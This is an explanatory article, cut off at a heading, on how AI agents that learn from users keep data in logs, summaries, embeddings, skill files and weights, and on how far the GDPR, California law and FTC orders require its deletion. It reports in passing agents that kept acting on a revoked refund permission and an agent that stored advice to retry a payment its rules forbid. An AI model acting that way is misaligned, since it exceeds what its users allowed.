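# Deletion, correction and unlearning in AI agents that learn from their users' data

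## What an agent keeps from its work, and what deleting it can mean

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that reads and writes text, carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a calendar or a code editor. Many agents begin every task from a blank state, but others work for the same person for weeks and keep what they pick up. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of this second group by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines them by persistence rather than constant running, meaning that what an agent does at a given moment depends on state it accumulated before the current prompt.

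The state an agent keeps from its work includes personal data, standing instructions and the agent's own conclusions about what works. A forget request is a demand, by a user or someone acting for the user, that the agent remove specified information. Honouring one is harder than deleting a row from a database, because the agent copies, condenses and sometimes trains on the information it receives, and because people mean different things by "forget". Computer scientists have worked on one part of the problem, unlearning, for over a decade. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer affects it, without full retraining. It does not remove information stored outside the trained model, where an agent keeps much of what it has learned.

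### Where one door code goes

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. The agent writes a summary at the end of the day and also stores the code as a separate fact. A week later, it uses the summary to add an entry to Alice's profile. If Alice then deletes her message, the code remains in the summary, the separate fact and the profile entry. It may also be in the search index, unused pages of the database file and the most recent backup, and agents with more components can keep it in more places.

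The message first enters the chat log, the saved transcript, and the context window, the text the model reads each time it produces a reply. The window also holds the operator's instructions, the recent conversation and whatever the agent has looked up. Its size is limited, so an agent on a long job replaces older turns with a summary that the model writes, a step called compaction. The summary may include the code.

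The software that serves the model also keeps a key-value cache for the text in the context window. For every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads, the model computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to produce later tokens. The software stores these numbers to avoid computing them again. The numbers for the text after the door code depend partly on the code, so deleting its five digits does not remove its influence from the rest of the cache. Caches are usually short-lived. For example, Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prompt caching* gives lifetimes of five minutes or one hour, after which the company deletes the contents.

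Agent memory lasts longer. It consists of text, facts and vectors that the agent keeps outside the model and feeds back into later prompts. Much of it is derived memory, meaning anything, such as Alice's profile entry, that the agent wrote from earlier records. OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents, keeps its memory in plain text files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes one file for the user's preferences, one for lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file of notes for each day. A scheduled background process, which the developers call "dreaming", distils the daily notes into the long-term file. It gives priority to items the agent has recalled often, which could well include a door code.

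Most such systems use embeddings to find relevant memories. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so passages about similar things have similar lists. When Alice asks how a courier can get in, the agent computes the embedding of her question, picks the memories with the nearest embeddings and pastes their text into the context window. This step is called retrieval. People can't read an embedding directly, but an attacker can recover much of the original text from it, so Ameur and colleagues treat embeddings as derived data that must also be deleted.

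Some agents also save procedures as skill files. A skill file is a page of instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads when a similar task comes up. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, an open-source framework, writes these files from its own experience. An agent that once arranged a parcel delivery for Alice may have saved a skill for letting couriers in, with 74200 as one of the steps.

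The code may also end up in a training set. A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training and store what the model learned. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, which can be chat logs. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the user has the relevant setting on. Another method, which needs less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's output. The system in *DPPM* (2026) turns a user's interaction history into an adapter of the common LoRA (low-rank adaptation) type, which then shapes the answers with none of that history in the prompt. It is hard to predict whether a model would memorize a five-digit code mentioned only once in its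 training data. Memorization varies by example and by model, as Xu, Du and colleagues note in the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026).

| Place | Form | What removing the code takes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Text | Delete the message, then deal with backups and unused database pages |
| Context window | Text | Cut the passage and any summary that restates it |
| Key-value cache | Numbers computed from text | Discard everything from the message onward and recompute |
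| Extracted fact, summary, profile entry | Text | Edit or delete, once someone has found it |
| Embedding | Vector | Delete it and rebuild the part of the index that held it |
| Skill file | Text or code | Edit the step or delete the file |
| Training set | Text | Delete the example; models that already trained on it stay as they are |
| Adapter | A small set of weights | Discard the whole adapter, or retrain it without the example |
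| The model's own weights | A very large set of weights | Retrain without the example, or attempt unlearning |

Someone can open a text entry, change one line and leave the rest alone. Weights have no separate line for the door code, because each training example shifts many numbers slightly and each number is affected by many examples. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep an agent's memory in text, since revising weights takes a lot of resources and can damage other knowledge. It adds that caches and similar internal representations are hard to inspect or to trace back to a particular conversation. Deleting a text entry can still leave a copy behind, however. When Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source memory layer, they found that its delete operation wrote the deleted memory's text into a history table.

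### What the person may be asking for

In the simplest case, the user wants personal data erased. Alice may want her code deleted because it has leaked, or because she has moved out and it now protects someone else. She wants nobody to be able to recover it from the system, including someone who steals the server next year. An agent that answers "I don't know" while its daily summary still contains the code has failed her. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test requests that range from deleting a single fact to deleting a whole category, such as everything medical, or everything from a certain period. Some requests target a conclusion that the user never stated but that other stored facts imply.

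A user who withdraws an instruction or a preference wants the agent to stop acting on it. Say a shop owner tells an agent in March to approve refunds up to €200 without asking, and cancels the permission in May. The log can still show that the permission once existed, and an accountant may need it to. But the agent should also stop acting on plans and skills that it wrote while the permission was in force. Deleting the words of the instruction is a poor way to achieve this. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a revoked preference was removed from the source text, the agent still acted on it in 80% of test episodes, without ever writing the forbidden phrase. The model's own summary had restated the preference in other words.

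An agent also has to recognise when a user has withdrawn something. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, warn against always replacing older statements with the newest one. A new statement may update a fact that has changed, correct something that was never true, or apply in a different setting from the old one. For example, a user who asks for short replies at work and long ones at home has not withdrawn either request.

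Bad lessons often contain no personal data, and the user may not know they exist. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives an illustration from travel booking. The task's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. The agent tries it anyway, the booking system rejects the payment, and the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order. It then stores advice to reorder them and try again. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a similar misreading in real logs. A manual review of agents' stored experience found one agent that had taken the filters on a wrong category page as proof that it had reached the right one.

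Here success means removing the advice and keeping the true record. It is useful to know that the booking system refused a travel certificate, so wiping the whole episode would be over-deletion, the loss of information or ability that nobody asked to remove. A lesson stored as text can be removed cleanly. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world of blocks and wrote what they learned in memory files. Almost all of them discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files, and the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change. This test covered only one agent and one sharply defined trick, recorded in searchable files. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) compares keeping the same lesson in the current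 context, in a skill file and in a trained adapter, which has no text to delete.

### Three standards for calling it gone

The weakest standard requires only that the agent stop mentioning the information. ChatGPT has a control labelled "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references without deleting the source. That may be all the user wants for an unwelcome reminder of an old illness or a former partner, but it offers little protection for a secret. Yao and colleagues found that an agent told to forget something appeared to have done so when they tested it with one ordinary task, but revealed the information every time when they tried six different ways of extracting it.

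A stronger standard requires that nobody can work the information out from what remains. Residual recovery measures how often someone can still infer a deleted fact from everything that survives, whether or not the agent would retrieve it. Results under the two standards can differ widely. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) planted secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that reveal them only when combined. In one pattern, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and dinner records name the owner's spouse. The researchers then deleted the message that stated each secret. With a store that retrieves whole past sessions, the agent still answered about 17 to 29% of questions about the secrets correctly, depending on the model. When given the relevant surviving records directly, the same models answered 97 to 99% correctly. The researchers had picked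 out those records, so the higher figure shows what can still be inferred from the store, not what a casual snooper would find.

The strongest of the three is the never-saw-it standard, under which the agent should behave as if it had never encountered the removed information. Yao and colleagues define it as requiring that the agent's future behaviour be indistinguishable from that of a hypothetical agent with the same history minus that information. This standard catches failures that the others miss, such as when the agent approves a refund without comment because of a cancelled permission. The counterpart for a trained model on its own is the retrain standard, under which an unlearned model should behave like one trained from scratch without the data in question.

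Each of these standards is stricter than the last only if "it" means the information and not one message. The twin of Yao and colleagues skips the target at the step where it enters and keeps every other observation. If other records imply the secret, as they do in *MemCut*, the twin could infer it too, and an agent could match its twin perfectly while residual recovery stayed near 100%. Similarly, a backup can hold the door code for years without affecting anything the agent does. Alice's request therefore needs the second standard even if the agent meets the third. The shop owner needs the third standard for the agent's actions, but not the second. The same is true of the bad travel lesson, except that the user may never have made a request, so someone else has to notice the problem.

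Xu and colleagues name three kinds of residue that an incomplete removal can leave. Content residue is information that someone can still read, such as the door code in a backup. Behavioural residue is continuing influence on decisions, such as a refund skill that remains after the permission it was based on has ended. Derivational residue is material from which someone can reconstruct the information, such as the contract, the filing and the dinner records.

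### Why continual learning makes removal harder

A customer database has copies and backups too, but its rows are mostly independent, so a clerk can delete one customer's telephone number without affecting another customer's entry. An agent's memories build on one another because the agent retrieves related memories when new messages arrive, and the model uses both to write new memories, which can be retrieved for later prompts. In one run by Ameur and colleagues, a model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. When a small model wrote the memories, 14 of 35 planted secrets appeared word for word in derived memories. If the model also reads earlier summaries when it summarizes a session, the new summary can depend, directly or indirectly, on more than a hundred turns.

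Deleting a record properly therefore means dealing with its closure, which is the record together with everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. The closure of Alice's message includes the fact, the summary and the profile entry, even though the agent wrote the profile entry without looking at the message. Finding the closure requires the lineage, a log of which memories the agent wrote from which earlier ones. Searching for the digits of Alice's code can miss memories, because a summary may say that the code is her old postcode.

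Whether deleting source data also removes the memories derived from it depends on how the system builds its memory. Anthropic's assistant Claude used to rebuild a synthesis of the user's chats every 24 hours, so a deleted conversation dropped out at the next update. The current version saves individual topics during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation no longer removes the resulting entries, which the user has to delete separately. OpenAI says much the same about saved memories in ChatGPT. Rebuilding memory from the remaining sources can remove deleted material without any tracing, but a system that keeps adding to its memory needs a record of where each entry came from. OpenClaw tracks the sessions behind the entries it ingests automatically, and its forget command removes those whose source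 it can identify. According to its documentation, this does not physically erase the underlying storage.

Training accumulates in a similar way. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) describes agents that each train their own adapter in successive waves, with every wave starting from the weights the previous one left. If the door code was among the examples in the first wave, it affected the starting weights for the second and, through them, the third. Removing the example from the training set afterwards does not change these weights. The sure way to remove its influence is to restore the adapter from before the first wave and repeat the training without the example, which requires someone to have kept both the old adapter and the rest of the data.

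Memory and weights can also each restore what was deleted from the other. The agent in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) combines working context, text memory and a fast-changing adapter, which it updates in the middle of a task. In a design like this, a model that has learned the door code can write it into a new summary after the user has cleared the old one, and an overlooked summary can put the code back into the weights in the next round of training. Xu and colleagues use the term "split forgetting" for cases where removal succeeds in one place but another still exposes the information, allows its reconstruction or leads the agent to act on it. No method that works on the memory store alone can prevent this. Ameur and colleagues, whose method makes a forgotten message and its whole closure unreadable, list what it cannot remove: whatever the weights already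 hold, whatever Alice also said in another message, and every copy that left the system before she asked.

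## What the law requires, and how it has been enforced

Data protection law gives people a right to have information about themselves deleted. Legislators wrote most of it before agents had memories, so regulators and courts have had to apply it to chat logs, summaries and trained models. The most detailed rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When Alice uses a commercial assistant, the controller is normally the company that runs it. If she runs an open-source agent on her own laptop for private purposes, her use is exempt as household activity, but a company whose servers process her prompts still has duties.

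Under the GDPR, personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Alice's door code qualifies because the company holds it under her account and it opens her door. The bad lesson about travel certificates contains no personal data, so nobody has a legal right to have it removed. If the shop owner trades under his own name, the record of his cancelled refund permission is probably his personal data, but erasing it isn't what he wants. Contract law determines whether a refund binds him if the agent approves it after the cancellation.

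### The GDPR applied to a door code

People can demand erasure under Article 17 only on certain grounds. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, the controller must erase data that it no longer needs for the original purpose, that it used with consent the person has since withdrawn, or that it processed unlawfully. It must also erase data when the person objects to its use, unless the controller has overriding grounds to continue. Two further grounds apply when another law requires the controller to erase the data and when an online service collected the data from a child.

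Alice has an easy case. If she has moved out, the assistant no longer needs the code. If the company asked for her consent to remember things, she can withdraw it without giving a reason. She would have more trouble if the company relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that needs no consent. She would then have to object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company could contest her objection.

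Article 17(3) lists exceptions that let a controller keep data as far as it needs to for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task under EU or national law, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims. Under the last exception, if someone has used Alice's code to burgle the flat and she is suing the courier firm, the company may keep the messages that show who had the code.

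The company can easily find the message in the chat log and delete it. The right also covers the summary, because it applies to the data and not to a particular record of it. It extends to what others conclude about a person, too. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were both the candidate's personal data. On that reasoning, a line in Alice's profile is her personal data even though a model wrote it, and a company that deletes her message but keeps that line has not fully complied.

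Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. If Alice changes the code instead of moving out, the profile entry becomes wrong and she can have it corrected. The log is still accurate as a record of what she said in March, and in *Nowak* the Court judged accuracy by the purpose for which someone holds the data. Article 16 also lets people complete a record with a supplementary statement. The shop owner could have a note added that the refund permission ended in May, while keeping the evidence that it once existed.

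Under Article 19, a controller that erases or corrects data must tell every recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and must name the recipients if the person asks. An agent may have passed the code to a courier's booking site, a calendar service and a separate company that computes embeddings. It can tell them only if it kept a record of what it sent where. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, recommends in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that organisations sharing training data use programming interfaces or download logs for this reason, and that they include a duty to pass deletions on in their licences.

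Under Article 12, the controller must respond without undue delay and within one month, which it can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests if it tells the person. A month is ample time to change a log or a summary but short for changing a model. An earlier version of the French guidance, CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), suggested retraining periodically so that one run could satisfy many requests, and allowed the two extra months where the extent of the work justified them.

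The law would require the company to retrain the model only if the model itself contained Alice's personal data. Her message in the training set is clearly personal data, and the company can delete it like any other text. Regulators disagree about whether the model's weights also contain personal data.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The clearest argument that a language model does not contain personal data comes from *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg. Software first cuts a name such as "Mia Müller" into tokens ("M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller"), and training then adjusts numbers that represent how tokens relate to one another. The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", but the same tokens also serve for many other words, and the paper argues that the name itself is not stored anywhere.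 The Court of Justice's earlier cases concerned things like IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which serve to point to a particular person or object. Hamburg argues that relations between tokens have no such function and therefore do not "relate" to anyone. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key exists that would turn the weights back into the training text.

Models sometimes reproduce their training data, but Hamburg answers that a plausible output may match the training text by chance. It also argues that reproduction typically takes a deliberate attack, and in *Breyer* (2016) the Court counted only means of identification that are lawful and do not require disproportionate effort. An attacker needs expertise, and also needs access to the training data to tell a memorised fact from an invented one. Researchers had reported extracting personal information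 for about $200, but Hamburg replies that this figure covers only the queries, not the experts' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

If Hamburg is right, people can demand erasure from a model's inputs and outputs and from the databases around it, but not from the model itself. It also follows that a firm does not break the law by using a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

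The point about verification is weaker for secrets than for biographies. A thief who extracts a five-digit door code from a model can check it by trying it on the door, without needing the training set. Other German regulators have also taken a different view of memorisation. When opening a consultation, the federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, Baden-Württemberg's authority holds that numbers used to encode data can identify a person.

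The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, chose to have anonymity judged model by model. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB reasons that information can relate to a person even when an encoding hides the connection, as long as software can reveal it, so personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

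The time, money and available technology needed for an attack, which Hamburg emphasises, still matter under this approach, because regulators must consider the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. But they weigh these factors as evidence about a particular model, and a finding could change as attacks become easier. The Board also wants regulators to consider people who gain access to a model without the developer intending it. A developer may fairly object that the Board gives no number for "insignificant" and asks for proof of a negative about every person in the data. The Board's answer is, in effect, that models differ too much for a general rule, and its own examples support this. For instance, a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce that person's voice.

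An adapter that a company trains on a single user's history, like the one in *DPPM*, is meant to reflect that user, so Hamburg's argument that training dissolves individuals into general patterns is weakest there. The company also knows exactly whose data went in. In *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), the Swiss law firm VISCHER proposes a position between the two, in which whether a model holds personal data depends on who writes the inputs and who has access to the outputs. The same weights could then hold personal data for one company but not for another.

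Courts have also disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters were copies. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. The courts applied different copyright laws to different models, and neither decided what counts as personal data.

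### When a filter is enough

Accepting the Board's test leaves a practical problem, because nobody can simply delete one person's data from a model's weights. The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, and that people's rights therefore apply to them. What a company must do depends on proportionality, which weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm if it came out, as when a model describes someone as a criminal or as dead, against the computing, energy, staff and money that retraining would take. In the 2024 version of its guidance, the CNIL wanted developers to consider retraining whenever this was not disproportionate, and then to give users the updated model.

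If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL expects robust filters on the system's output. It prefers general rules to blacklists of particular people, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. In Alice's case, a general rule might stop the assistant from giving out access codes for private homes. A blacklist would have to include 74200, or something computed from it, which would create another record to protect.

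The best argument for this approach is that a developer with millions of people in its training data could not retrain its model from scratch for each one, so a rule requiring this would protect no one. The approach is weaker legally, because Article 17(3) does not list cost as an exception. The CNIL reaches its balancing test by treating erasure as mostly a consequence of the right to object, which does allow a controller to put forward compelling reasons. But Article 17 contains no such balancing test for cases where Alice withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal basis for processing her data.

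A filter also meets only the weakest of the three standards for deletion, which is that the agent should stop mentioning the information. Someone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter. The EDPB tells regulators to consider direct access to the model when they assess whether it is anonymous, and the CNIL itself calls current filters imperfect.

Another part of the French guidance can make the stronger remedy impossible. A company that can't identify the people in its training data does not have to keep the data just to answer their requests. This makes sense for privacy, but a company that deletes the data can no longer remove one person's examples and retrain.

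The CNIL is stricter about information kept outside the weights. It considers it technically possible for people to exercise their rights over text that a system retrieves from a connected knowledge base. Requests should go to whoever added the knowledge base, which may not be the company that developed the model. Agent memory works in much the same way, so this is probably the closest thing to a French rule on it. Regulators elsewhere have begun to address agents explicitly. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agentic AI in January 2026, and Spain's data protection authority published guidance in February that covers the risks of agent memory.

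For models that adapt to what users tell them, the EDPB also says regulators may ask whether people knew they were providing personal data for this purpose, and whether the data changes only their own service or everyone's. It suggests voluntary measures, such as leaving time between collecting a training set and using it so that people can object first. For an agent that trains on yesterday's conversations, that delay would be the protection requiring the least work, since deleting data before training takes almost no effort.

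### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that, under the proposed wording of Article 4(1) of the GDPR, data would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed the change. They wanted the definition to state what personal data is rather than what it isn't, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

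The member states dropped the proposed change in their negotiating position, which they agreed on 21 October 2026 and the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymised data, which is data stripped of direct identifiers such as names. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) described a September draft under which such data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. That could help a laboratory that receives chat logs without names, but it would do little for the company that runs Alice's assistant and knows who she is.

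None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The European Parliament had not settled its position when the Council settled its own, and negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until it does. The privacy group noyb had counted more than a thousand amendments in the Parliament (*Ranking*, 2026). The current definition therefore remains in force, and the disagreement about models that comes with it continues.

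A different part of the package could matter more for deletion. An article in the Council's text would let companies generally rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop or run AI. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, calls this "digital expropriation" in the group's *AI* (2026). The member states present it as a clarification of the lawful grounds, with safeguards. A company that relies on legitimate interests does not need consent, so its users have no consent to withdraw. Alice would have to object instead, and the company could try to show that its reasons outweigh hers.

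### California

The United States has no general federal right to deletion. The best-known state law is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data volume. A consumer can ask such a business to delete personal information "which the business has collected from the consumer". The business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if it gives notice. It must pass the request to its service providers and, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, to third parties to which it sold or shared the data. The state's regulations let the business delay deleting data in archives and backups until it restores or next uses them.

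In 2024 California's legislature settled a question that divides European regulators, which is whether an AI model can contain personal information. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Hamburg's argument about tokens would fail under this wording, because the test is what a model can output, regardless of how it stores information. But the amendment does not explain how a business should delete personal information from a model, or whether a filter that blocks the output would also take the system outside the definition.

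The right to delete covers only information "collected from the consumer", which may create a larger gap for agents. The right to know is broader. California's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to know about inferences a business generates internally. If Alice tells her agent that she sees a cardiologist on Tuesdays, she provided that fact and can have it deleted. If the agent concludes that she has a heart condition, the company could argue that it didn't collect that from her. Alice could reply that the inference only restates her information in another form, as a summary of her door code clearly does.

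The statute also has a longer list of exceptions than the GDPR. A business may keep what it reasonably needs to complete a transaction, maintain security, fix errors, protect free speech, carry out certain research or comply with the law. It may also keep information for internal uses the consumer would reasonably expect from the relationship. An agent company might claim that learning from past conversations is such a use, but that would be hard to defend when the customer has just asked it to forget one of those conversations.

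### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has taken the strongest measures against trained models. Since 2019 it has required several companies to destroy improperly obtained data and the models or algorithms they built from it.

| Year | Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
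| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Deceived Facebook users to harvest their data through a personality quiz | The data, and algorithms or equations that came from it |
| 2021 | Everalbum | Kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them, and misled users about face recognition | The photos, certain face embeddings, and face recognition models it had trained on users' images |
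| 2022 | WW International and Kurbo | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without parental consent | The data, and models or algorithms built with it |
| 2023 | Ring | Let staff view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Data, models and algorithms from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| 2023 | Rite Aid | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images, and models or algorithms built from them |

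The Everalbum order is the closest to a forget request, because people had asked to leave and the company had promised to delete their data. The order covered two kinds of derived data, the embeddings and the models. The FTC reasoned that a company should not keep what it gained from data it had no right to use. It was therefore enough that the company had trained on the photos, and the FTC did not need to show that any of them survived in the weights. This reasoning avoids the European dispute about whether models store personal data.

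In a 2023 case, the FTC alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete what their children had said to the voice assistant Alexa, the company deleted the audio but kept machine-generated transcripts in some of its databases. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, and the settlement barred it from using voice data subject to deletion requests to create or improve its products. A transcript is a simpler derivative than an agent's summary, but the alleged failure was the same as in the door-code example: deleting the original but leaving a copy in another form.

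These outcomes are weak evidence of how a contested case would end. Most are settlements, so no judge weighed the companies' objections, and each concerned systems the company had built for a particular purpose. Destroying a whole model meets the retrain standard for one person's data, but it also removes everyone else's contribution. The FTC is not known to have required this for a large general-purpose language model.

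European regulators have similar powers. According to the EDPB, they can order a company to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that is not possible and the measure would be proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. They can do this even if nobody affected has requested it, and they may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

### ChatGPT's false statements and the Italian fine

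The main European cases about chatbots have concerned false information. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for Schrems. Ruschemeier writes in *Generative AI and Data Protection* that OpenAI neither corrected the date nor answered his request to know what data it processed. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could block output about him but could not correct the date, and blocking would have hidden accurate information as well.

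The second complaint, filed with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, concerned a more serious error. ChatGPT had falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, that he had murdered two of his children and was serving a 21-year sentence. It mixed this with true details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the model might still contain the false information and asked the regulator to order that information deleted. No ruling on either complaint had been made public by mid-2025.

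Earlier, in March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data. When the service returned a month later, OpenAI had added ways for people to object to the use of their data for training and to request the erasure of inaccurate information. OpenAI considered correction technically impossible at the time, so in practice erasure under Article 17 took the place of correction under Article 16.

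In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, had not informed people adequately, had failed to report a data breach to the Garante and had no adequate age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while it heard OpenAI's appeal, and annulled the fine in March 2026. The Garante had not ordered OpenAI to remove anything from its models, so the appeal did not test whether a regulator can order such a removal.

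### Duties to keep

A company that receives a forget request may have a legal duty to refuse it. Under US procedure, parties must take reasonable steps to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, which lawyers call a litigation hold. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI, which the *New York Times* and other publishers were suing over copyright, to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The publishers feared that the deleted logs would have shown people using ChatGPT to get around their paywalls.

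The order covered consumer accounts and most business use of OpenAI's API, but not its enterprise and education products or customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their data. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. In October the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve chats after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving data from some accounts the publishers had identified. For more than four months, when users covered by the order deleted a chat, it disappeared from their view but OpenAI kept a copy.

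How such an order fits with the GDPR is debatable. The exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so an order from a New York court does not qualify. The wording of the exception for legal claims has no such limit, and a company could rely on it to keep evidence it needs. Keeping millions of unrelated conversations, including Alice's message about her door, would be harder to justify on that basis.

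Some duties to keep records apply even without a lawsuit. US broker-dealers must keep business communications for at least three years, and tax laws require shops to keep refund records. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A company can follow these rules without letting the agent use the records. The shop owner can keep the old refund permission for the accountant in an archive that the agent never retrieves from, although this would not satisfy someone who wants no copy to exist.

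The public also has an interest in accurate history, and two European courts have let people make information about themselves harder to find by name without destroying the record. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice let a man have links to an old newspaper notice about his debts removed from searches for his name, while the notice stayed in the newspaper's archive. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), accepting an order that the newspaper *Le Soir* anonymise the online version of a 1994 article about a fatal road accident, after the driver had served his sentence and been rehabilitated. The newspaper's original archive remained intact.

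Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025), in *The Right to Be Remembered*, argue that people also need protection from being left out. They point out that a search engine shows many sources, while a language model condenses them into a single answer. Whatever it omits can disappear from public view, and people with little written about them online are most at risk. They propose a right, not found in existing law, to be represented truthfully by AI systems and not omitted. This would conflict with Article 17 if it required systems to retain information about people who want to be left alone, but it need not require that. The argument is strongest for scientists, artists and witnesses whose work others might quietly remove, and has little bearing on a door code stored in a private assistant.

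With a personal agent, the conflict is often between people who share a record. If Alice and her flatmate use the same household agent, a conversation about a rent dispute is personal data about both of them. One may want it deleted while the other needs it as evidence. The GDPR's exception for legal claims can protect the person who needs the evidence, but the regulation has no special rule for shared memories.

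### Derived memory has not been before a court

No court or regulator is known to have decided whether a person who deletes a conversation from an AI agent is entitled to the removal of the summaries, profile entries and skills that the agent wrote from it. The text of the GDPR and the *Nowak* judgment suggest that the person is entitled to this wherever those records still relate to them. The Everalbum and Amazon cases and the French view of connected knowledge bases also suggest this. But a company could reasonably argue that it may keep a skill file containing only the general steps for letting in a courier, after removing the code and Alice's name. If nobody can link the steps to her, they are no longer her personal data, even though the agent would not have written them without her.

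The cases also leave open how hard a company must search. Articles 17 and 19 apply to copies that the company can't easily find, such as a paraphrase in an old summary, but neither explicitly requires it to log which memories were derived from which. A company without such a log could argue that finding every derivative takes disproportionate effort. A regulator could reply that the company chose to build a memory it couldn't trace, even though Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to design their systems with data protection in mind.

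Unlearning is equally untested as a legal remedy. No regulator is known to have accepted or rejected an unlearned model as complying with Article 17. The EDPB mentions unlearning as a technique that developers could assess when someone shows that a model has memorised their data, and lists methods for suppressing personal data after training among possible safeguards.

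## Proofs about removing data from model weights

A regulator deciding whether an unlearned model complies with Article 17 would need a definition of successful unlearning. Computer scientists mostly use the retrain standard, which compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set, which is all the training data except what someone wants removed (the forget set). Researchers have proved that certain methods meet this standard for simple models. They have also proved that a popular family of methods cannot meet it in general when a developer trains a model in stages, as happens with an agent that learns while it works.

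### The standard as a formula

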